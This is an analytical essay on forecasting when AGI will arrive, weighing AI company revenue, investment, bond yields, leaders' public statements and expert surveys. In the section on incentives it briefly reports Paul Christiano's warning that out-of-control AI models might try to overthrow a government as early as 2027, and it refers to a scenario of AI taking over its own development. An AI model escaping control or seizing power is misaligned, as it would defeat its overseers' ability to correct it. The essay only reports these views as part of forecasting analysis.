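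OpenAI's run rate combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so adding their run rates gives only an approximate total.

Growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. OpenAI's run rate hardly moved in October and November, leaving it nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The Journal's sources blame much of this on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

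### Revenue as a proxy for capability

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of three ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. As of August 2026, its method has four steps.

1. Measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite of many benchmark scores.
2. Fit an exponential curve from the ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. Chip makers such as Nvidia don't count.
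3. Guess how much that developer will be earning when it has just achieved an automated coder.
4. Read off the ECI score that matches that revenue, and use the project's wider model of AI research to estimate when AI will reach it.

So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) / 15)

R₀ and E₀ are today's revenue and ECI score, and R is the predicted revenue at a future score E. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so extending the curve means revenue grows tenfold every year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon and use a median current rate of five to seven times a year. If the index keeps rising at its present pace, revenue would grow tenfold for every 18 to 21 points at that rate.

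Suppose, for illustration, that the leading company will have revenue of $1 trillion a year when it achieves an automated coder. Starting from Anthropic's $71 billion in September 2026, revenue would have to grow about fourteenfold. That would take about 14 months if revenue grew tenfold a year, and 16 to 20 months if it grew five- to sevenfold. If the right threshold were $10 trillion, reaching it would take another 14 to 17 months at five- to sevenfold growth. A tenfold error in the threshold therefore has a limited effect on the date if growth stays this fast, but it would move the date by more than two years if revenue only tripled each year.

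The forecast relates revenue to the ECI, rather than extending revenue over time, so that the wider model can allow for slower construction of data centres or for AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters acknowledge that the curve leaves out other causes of revenue growth. A company can also earn more by using a larger share of its computing power to serve customers, or by widening its margins. The relationship may also not be exponential. If Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate continued for a year, its revenue would multiply by 4.7, and at its October rate by 4.9, both slightly below the assumed range.

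All three of the AI Futures Project's methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which its forecasters find somewhat encouraging. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, but say they may still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Some readers of the project's update trusted the revenue method least. One argued that competition could keep revenue low however capable the models became. Another thought that pilot projects and vendor financing could raise revenue without any improvement in capability, and both could be right in different years.

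### From $100 billion to the world's wages

A simpler extrapolation asks when AI companies would earn as much as all the world's workers. The International Labour Organization estimates that labour receives about 52% of world income. World output was around $111 trillion in 2024, according to the World Bank, so labour income was roughly $58 trillion. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 was about $100 billion, or one 580th of that. The time needed to close the gap is

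years = ln(580) / ln(yearly growth factor)

which comes to 5.8 years at threefold growth and 2.8 years at tenfold growth.

| July of | Threefold yearly growth | Tenfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.1 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 2027 | $0.3 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $0.9 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.7 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 2030 | $8.1 trillion | |
| 2031 | $24 trillion | |
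| 2032 | $73 trillion | |
| Passes $58 trillion | Spring 2032 | Spring 2029 |

Allowing for wage growth adds only a few months. The choice of revenue growth rate makes a difference of three years, and there is little reason to treat either rate as the default. The leading companies' combined run rate grew 4.8-fold in 2025 and even faster in the first half of 2026, then slowed. Between the end of July and the end of October, threefold yearly growth would have brought the total to about $132 billion, and tenfold growth to about $178 billion. Anthropic's October figure plus $50 billion for OpenAI comes to $131 billion. Three months is too short a period to settle on a rate, but growth in those months was much closer to the threefold rate, which gives 2032, than to the tenfold rate, which gives 2029.

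Even with the right growth rate, the crossing date wouldn't be a date for AGI, partly because AI could cost less than the people it replaces. If it did all their work for a tenth of the price, its suppliers would earn $5.8 trillion, which threefold growth reaches in early 2030. Competition between suppliers makes low prices likely. OpenAI regained momentum in 2026 partly through aggressive price cuts. Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue rose by about $5.4 billion over the same period, and would have risen by about a tenth more without the cuts and discounts.

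Revenue can also change because customers switch products. If a firm moves its programmers from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic's revenue falls and OpenAI's rises, without any change in what AI can do. Adding the two companies' revenues together removes most of this effect. The AI Futures Project's method follows only the leading company, so switching affects it more.

A shortage of computing power could stop growth long before a lack of demand did. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $9 billion between January and June 2026, according to Khaleej Times. That was about 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, revenue of $58 trillion would require about $32 trillion of computing a year, close to 30% of world output, which nobody could build by 2029. In the third quarter, short-term computing contracts were already costing Anthropic significantly more than its multi-year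 deals, and the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss. Chips will get cheaper per unit of work, which loosens the limit, but cheaper chips also tend to lower prices for customers.

Much of the revenue also comes from a small range of uses. Anthropic's growth has depended heavily on coding, and its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A forecaster can't assume that revenue will spread to accountancy or nursing as fast as it grew in programming. Coding revenue might still be a useful marker for a narrower milestone. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) suggests watching whether it is about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. If, for illustration, 30 million people wrote software for an average of $50,000 a year, their combined income would be $1.5 trillion. Coding revenue above that level would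 be strong evidence that AI was doing a great deal of programming, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

Finally, revenue could lag behind AGI if a company built it and kept it for its own research, or released it to firms that took years to reorganise around it. The extrapolation can be wrong in either direction, and is mainly useful for showing how much the economy would have to change for revenue to keep growing at its current rate.

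### Capital spending: informed bets or a bubble?

Investors are betting heavily on that growth. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has signed computing commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Together, these commitments are more than twelve times the two companies' combined revenue run rate.

Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because it reflects informed bets by people with something to lose. Executives who sign investment contracts have seen unreleased models and internal sales figures. However, it is unclear exactly what they are betting on.

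Anthropic's share price helps to answer that. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). If investors will pay 20 times yearly profit for a mature company, Anthropic would need to earn $75 billion a year to justify that valuation. At a 30% profit margin, it would need revenue of $250 billion, about three times its October run rate and less than half a percent of world labour income. An investor who thought AGI was forty years away could buy the shares at that price without contradiction.

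The price also doesn't fit well with confidence that Anthropic will build AGI soon and keep a large share of the gains. If Anthropic earned profits equal to 5% of world labour income, or $2.9 trillion a year, the same multiple would make it worth $58 trillion. Ignoring discounting, a 2.6% chance of that outcome would account for the whole $1.5 trillion. Investors may think AGI is unlikely, or they may expect competition, taxes or a catastrophe to take the profits. A forecaster can't separate these beliefs using the share price alone, because it combines them.

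Investors can also be wrong, and many of them were nervous by late 2026. Unease about debt-funded AI investment had led to a global selloff in technology shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed financial details. OpenAI reduced its funding round and its target valuation. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Cloud and chip companies depend on OpenAI as a customer, so its financial trouble could spread to them. If suppliers also finance their customers, some of the revenue that seems to confirm the boom comes from the boom's own investment money.

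The usual reply is that the revenue is real. Anthropic's accounts mostly support this, but the reply is much less convincing for OpenAI. Anthropic's reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 came almost entirely from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which grew as the company became more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million, so its customers were roughly covering its costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also cites a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months and $131 billion still on hand out of $141 billion raised.

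A bubble wouldn't show that AGI was far off. Railway investors in the 1840s lost fortunes on a technology that went on to transform transport. A crash would affect timelines more directly by slowing the growth of computing power, which would delay AGI if progress depends on scale. For a timeline forecast, the size of the data centres that companies finish matters more than what their investors believed when they paid for them.

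### What interest rates imply

Share prices depend on which companies win. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, don't have that problem. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that these rates should be high if markets expected transformative AI soon. (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information.)

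People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead in ten years have no reason to save either. So both explosive growth and human extinction, if people see them coming, reduce the supply of savings and push interest rates up. A standard formula from growth theory captures this:

r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

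Nobody is certain, which makes the effect on yields much smaller. Suppose a bond pays one dollar in ten years, and there is a 20% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% after five years. If it does, people will be about four times richer when the bond pays out than they would have been, so the dollar will be worth about a quarter as much to them. On average the bond loses 15% of its value, so its annual yield rises by about 1.6 percentage points. On a thirty-year bond, the same 20% chance adds about 0.7 points, because the loss is spread over three times as many years. A 20% chance of extinction within five years would add 2.2 points to the ten-year yield.

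When the essay appeared, inflation-protected thirty-year US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5%, which it cited as a sign that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within thirty years. By 2025 the yield was nearer 2.5%. Other factors could explain this rise, although a chance of AGI of about one in four would also produce an increase of that size. The same yield rose by about two points during 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, while central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. Government deficits also affect it, as does borrowing to build data centres, which companies may do without expecting AGI if they expect to sell a lot of computing.

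The argument also depends on several assumptions. Most savers have to share in the growth. If workers expect AI to take their jobs and leave the gains to shareholders, they may save more, which lowers rates. Uncertainty about future income has the same effect. An extra dollar must also matter less to people as they get richer, which might not hold if AI made it possible to buy something like an extra century of life. Enough traders also have to notice that rates are too low. Someone who bets against long-term bonds may have to pay to hold the position for years before being proved right, and a trader who correctly predicts extinction cannot benefit from the profits afterward. Chow and colleagues respond that people with short timelines should at least be borrowing more and saving less now, which would itself push rates up if there were enough of them.

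Changes in yields around particular dates are somewhat easier to interpret than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell, including those on inflation-protected bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors became less hopeful about growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or extraordinary abundance, had become less likely. Yields would be expected to rise if each release had persuaded investors that transformative AI was closer. However, the study covered few releases, and other news moved yields in the same weeks. Prices also respond only to surprises, so an impressive model can lower yields if investors had expected a better one.

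## Public statements by company leaders and prominent researchers

The people who run AI companies have seen several unreleased models, while almost none of the millions of savers whose expectations are reflected in bond yields have seen any. 80,000 Hours says these leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been more right than most about recent progress, though too optimistic. But their statements also help them raise money, so a forecaster has to work out how much of a statement comes from what the speaker knows.

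Some of that private knowledge matters a lot. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the speed-up appears only when models Anthropic hadn't released are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Outsiders couldn't have made the estimate from public models, and they still can't check it.

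### When a claim carries information

Suppose a company's internal tests show strong signs of AGI with a probability of 0.6 if AGI is within five years and 0.2 if it isn't. Anyone who saw those results would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Outsiders see only what the chief executive says. Suppose also that a chief executive with strong results always announces that AGI is near, and that one without them announces it anyway with probability b. Then the likelihood ratio of the announcement is

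(0.6 + 0.4b) / (0.2 + 0.8b)

| Chance of making the claim without strong results (b) | Likelihood ratio | Forecast moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 2.58 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any others. If a chief executive without good results would still say "AGI is near" nine times out of ten, outsiders learn almost nothing about the results from the statement, even when the results are good.

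In this example, a leader who declines to say that AGI is near lowers the forecast from 20% to about 11%, whatever the value of b. This is because only executives without strong results stay quiet, and they are half as common in a world where AGI is near (0.4 against 0.8). When a leader who has promised AGI for years stops doing so, the change deserves more attention than another promise would.

Estimating b is the hard part because it isn't always clear which forecast serves a speaker's interests. Talk of imminent AGI attracts investors, but by late 2026 it was also attracting demands for regulation. When Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving", a member of Congress responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A leader who expects that response has some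 reason to keep quiet. But Wang wanted the whole industry to change course, which can benefit a company that is behind its competitors.

### Statements against interest and costly actions

In the same month, OpenAI published research on how much its models speed up its own work. Mother Jones reports that the company found only a small increase in the rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one behind METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic. Because OpenAI profits from seeming close to AGI, this finding is more credible than a claim of a large speedup would be. It still deserves some skepticism, since a modest number may also calm regulators.

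Paul Christiano's incentives are harder to assess. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that out-of-control AI models might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 and that developers should probably slow down now. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself, and a slowdown is unlikely to help OpenAI's sales. However, his main job is running the Alignment Research Center, whose work on a fallback plan for controlling AI matters more if he is right.

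In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that AI insiders believe the technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to 杨 in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*. NDTV reported that he had left before his equity vested. Few people would give up shares in Anthropic to spread a claim they didn't believe, so b is probably small.

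That shows only that Coxon is sincere. If working at an AI company tends to convince people that AGI is near, there might be a 50% chance that an insider is convinced even when AGI is far off. Replacing 0.2 with 0.5 in the example cuts the likelihood ratio to 1.2, even if nobody bluffs. There is also a selection effect. If AGI is decades away and each of 1,000 insiders has a 0.3% chance of resigning with a dramatic warning, the chance that at least one does is 95%. One resignation is therefore weak evidence, and a forecaster would learn more from the proportion of well-placed staff who leave.

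### Sceptics' incentives

The US defence department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed Coxon's post as a mix of fear of data centres and fear of change. Michael leads the military's adoption of AI, and his department was then in court with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk. He would very likely have dismissed the warning whatever he knew about AI timelines.

Researchers who doubt that AGI is near have interests too. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has started a company to build an alternative to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the field, argues for combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Both would gain standing if language models stalled. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Marcus calls predictions of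 imminent AGI "marketing". He may be right about the motive, but that only makes the predictions uninformative and doesn't make a late date more likely.

Marcus has also made testable predictions. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year, no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked this correct. One commenter thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably pass one of the tasks, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but passing that task alone wouldn't have changed the verdict. Forecasters should give more weight to a graded prediction like this one than to Marcus's general opinion of the industry.

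### Turning a quotation into a forecast

Most public statements aren't ready to score. To make one testable, a forecaster has to fill in four things:

1. **Milestone.** What has to happen, in the speaker's own words, read together with what the speaker was discussing at the time?
2. **Deadline.** Which calendar date does "soon" or "in six months" mean, counting from the day of the statement?
3. **Probability.** How likely did the speaker say it was? If the answer is only "probably", the forecaster has to pick a number and record that it is a guess.
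4. **Resolution criteria.** Which data will settle the question, who judges, and what happens if the data don't exist?

It is best to decide what a public statement predicts before the outcome is known, so that nobody can choose the reading that gives the verdict they want. If the wording allows two readings, evaluators should treat each as a separate forecast.

Some statements can't be evaluated because no observation could contradict them. In a June 2025 essay, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described scientists' use of AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). He also wrote that scientists were reporting being two or three times more productive with AI, which a survey could check.

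### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." Six months ended in September 2025, so the deadline is fairly clear, but he gave no probability and didn't say whose code he meant.

jessicata marked the prediction "False in the relevant sense", and rejected the number of lines as a measure. A commenter objected that lines are a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code, though Amodei had been talking about jobs and may have meant economically useful code. jessicata replied that a simple script can generate any number of lines, so a worldwide count would be meaningless, while code merged at big technology companies would be a much better test.

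Later figures vary by company. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI was generating 75% of the company's new code, up from half the previous autumn. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the AI-authored share of pull requests rose fastest after Amodei's deadline passed.

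| Whose code | Share written by AI | Had it reached 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, counting every line | Nobody measures it | Impossible to say |
| Anthropic's merged code | Over 80% in May 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| Google's new code | About half in autumn 2025 | No |
| One company eager to adopt AI | About 90% of pull requests by April 2026 | Apparently not, but within about seven months |

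In October 2025 Amodei said that his prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure for the following May, unless he was counting something other than merged code or meant only particular teams. If he gave the prediction an 80% chance, his Brier score is 0.04 on his own reading and 0.64 on the Google reading.

Amodei's forecast was also wrong more about timing than direction. Anyone who dismissed his statement as hype in March 2025 and expected the share of code written by AI to stay in single digits was further from the truth by mid-2026 than he was. But the milestone was not a good proxy for AGI, because AI can write most of the code while people decide what to build and whether to ship it, as Demirer and colleagues' modest figure for extra releases suggests.

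### Musk, radiologists and "AGI 2027"

Elon Musk usually gives a deadline for his predictions. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he predicted digital superintelligence that year or "next year for sure", and defined it as "smarter than any human at anything". jessicata judged the first prediction mostly false. The second implies a probability close to 100%, so it would receive almost the worst possible Brier score if it failed. A single ordinary task at which some person still outperforms every AI system would refute it. In November 2026 Musk declared, without a test, that superintelligence was here. Predictions that stay about a year away every year have a b close to 1.

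Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have now passed. His forecast was partly right if the milestone is reading certain kinds of scan, but wrong if it is the whole job of a radiologist, which includes talking to patients and other doctors. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, but his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if he meant the whole job.

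The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, includes the prediction "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Several executives have already announced AGI in 2026, so someone will be able to call the prediction correct whatever happens. A usable version might read: "There is a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2027, a system on public sale will meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, as judged by a majority of the institute's panel." The 30% is a placeholder, since the report gives no probability.

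### Where prominent people stand

The statements below are the most recent dated ones that give a milestone or take a clear position. jessicata collected several of the 2025 statements. Altman called his target for an automated researcher an "internal goal" that the company might miss, as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. LeCun's comment appeared in the French magazine *Alliancy*, Marcus's in the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*, and Karpathy's on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

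| Person | Statement made | Date given | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (position published by Anthropic) | 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Powerful AI" that matches Nobel Prize winners' intellect in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | By January 2029, "probably" | AGI, undefined |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher, as a goal |
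| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | October 2025 | Possibly within a decade | Superintelligence |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | AI that can invent new scientific theories, as Einstein did with relativity |
| Geoffrey Hinton | November 2026 | "Maybe a year" | The time Congress has left to act |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | None | Human-level intelligence, which he thinks LLMs can't lead to |
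| Andrej Karpathy, co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | About 2035 | AI that does any economically valuable task at human level |
| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | None | He denies that GPT-6 Astra is AGI |

Averaging these dates would be meaningless because they refer to different things. Hinton's "maybe a year" is a political deadline, and Altman's March 2028 is a target for one kind of work. LeCun could be right about language models even if AGI arrived soon by another route. Anthropic's definition is less demanding than it sounds. A commenter on jessicata's list pointed out that the definition requires AI to do what a Nobel winner could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas Nobel-winning discoveries take years. Hassabis's milestone is closer to making such a discovery.

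In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Pachocki, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a joint paper on the pace of AI progress. They wrote, according to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and Hinton and Bengio are academics, so no single company's interest explains the paper. But the signatories read much the same evidence, and people with quite different median forecasts could agree to the wording "some tentative extrapolations suggest".

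### The experts who changed their minds

Several well-known forecasters moved their dates sharply in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in about 2030 and now expects one in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say everyone on the team now thinks such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Patel also revised his view, and Christiano set out his new view in his lectures.

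This update deserves more weight than a repeated opinion because the forecasters had to admit publicly that their model was wrong. Less than three months earlier, the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of such a fast acceleration below 4%. But the same team wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The update, whose title ends with "in 2027 After All", supports that earlier scenario, so it isn't purely embarrassing for them.

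The bigger problem is that most of these changes have the same cause. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single source of their update. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that the report "naively" points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Mother Jones mentions that she is married to Christiano to show how small this community is. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the November updates will be wrong together. Forecasters who have already taken the report into account should therefore update only slightly further for each person who found it convincing.

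Mowshowitz thinks many of these people should have updated their views months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration. The likelihood-ratio rule may explain why they waited. Anthropic might have claimed a speed-up whether or not there was one, while METR takes no money from AI laboratories and had less reason to exaggerate. But METR is not fully independent. Its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation, one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from the company during the project, and some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

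Karthik Tadepalli, by contrast, first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with his position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report is evidence about how fast AI is automating AI research, but not about how easily an automated researcher could build AI that beats experts in every other field. People who expect AGI late often doubt that second step. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, so even people alarmed by the report do not agree that the first step will happen that soon.

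### How "2034" became a date for AGI

News reports often leave out these distinctions. According to the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "May" could mean a probability of 5% or 60%, and "superintelligent AI" could mean an automated researcher or a system that outperforms people at everything.

A headline from October 2026 went wrong in more ways. Voss reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The change was supposed to have happened in January. The group's own statements give quite different dates:

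| When | Whose forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028; 2027 the most likely year |
| December 2025 | Model run with Lifland's median settings | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Same run | Superhuman AI researcher | March 2032 |
| December 2025 | Same run | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Around January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Not specified | "Around 2030" |
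| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |

The 2034 date referred to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is far more than AGI requires. The date most likely came from Lifland's settings rather than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's answer at the time was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

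The starting point was also wrong. A co-author of the scenario explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, though other members had later medians. If "around 2030" referred to a similar milestone, his January revision was about two years, not the seven implied by Voss's headline. Further down, Voss correctly gives 2034 for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding, but readers who stopped at the headline would have missed this.

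By October the January revision was also out of date. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter. Anyone who lengthened a forecast because of Voss's headline was responding to a nine-month-old change, when the latest change had been in the opposite direction. The group moved its dates earlier again 29 days after the headline.

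## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish forecasts for a living. Most AI researchers have never publicly predicted a date for AGI, and their views may differ from those of the people who have. The best-known attempt to learn their views is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In the latest survey, in December 2024, researchers collectively gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of being feasible by 2042. That date was 2047 in the survey a year earlier and 2060 in the 2022 survey.

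### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts invites researchers who published at leading AI venues in the previous year to take its surveys. It used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and six venues in 2023. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, all those whose contact details it could find, and 2,778 responded. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, gives the response rate as 15%, which is respectable for a list of this size. A similar survey by another team got 4%.

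The December 2024 round had a slightly lower response rate. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts was left with 1,580 respondents, and it published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. By then the answers were 21 months old, so the 2042 date does not reflect how researchers reacted to the events of 2025 and 2026.

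When at least 85% of the people invited to a survey don't answer, those who do may not be representative. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano considered a case in which researchers who worry about AI risk are three times as likely to respond as those who don't. If 20% of researchers were worried, they would then make up about 40% of respondents. If researchers who expect AGI early were also three times as likely to respond, a date by which half the respondents expect AGI might be accepted by only a quarter of the field.

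AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents around $50, sending many reminders and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also checked who had not replied in 2023 and found that people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. They expect HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the date slightly earlier. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the six venues than they used to. Grace knows of a few researchers who avoid the survey because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of non-respondents, but she doubts this.

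None of these effects looks large enough to move the date by decades. The wording of the questions can.

### Two ways to ask for a date

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how the 2022 and 2023 surveys split respondents at random into two halves. One half gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The median answers in 2023 were:

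| What researchers supplied | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of years | 10% chance within 5 years | 50% within 20 years | 90% within 50 years |
| Probability | 10% chance within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |

Researchers asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability put a 50% chance on it within 20 years, compared with 40 years for those asked how probable HLMI was within a given number of years. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the difference must come from the format rather than from who answered.

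Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found that the 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) in one format and 34 years away (about 2057) in the other. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The format also shifted answers in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

It isn't clear why the format matters so much. Someone with no firm view might give a low or middling percentage for any year on the form. But asking for the year in which the chance reaches 50% presupposes that there is such a year, and perhaps that it isn't extremely far away. Whatever the reason, many of these researchers probably didn't have a settled date in mind before AI Impacts asked them for one.

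### From three answers to one curve

Three points don't make a probability distribution, so AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long late tail. If a respondent gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for three dates, the fitted curve F is the one that minimises

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

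It then averages the curves year by year, so the combined probability for 2040 is the mean of everyone's probability for 2040. The headline date is the year in which the mean probability reaches 50%.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always pass through three points, and it sometimes misses one badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly hardly changed the combined result.

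The method of averaging the answers matters more. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 5% and 80%. The mean is 29% because the one high answer pulls it up, but the median would be 5% whether that answer was 6% or 80%. In the real data, the mean gives higher probabilities than the median for early years and lower ones for late years. Switching to the median therefore makes the forecast look more certain, with less chance of a very early or very late date.

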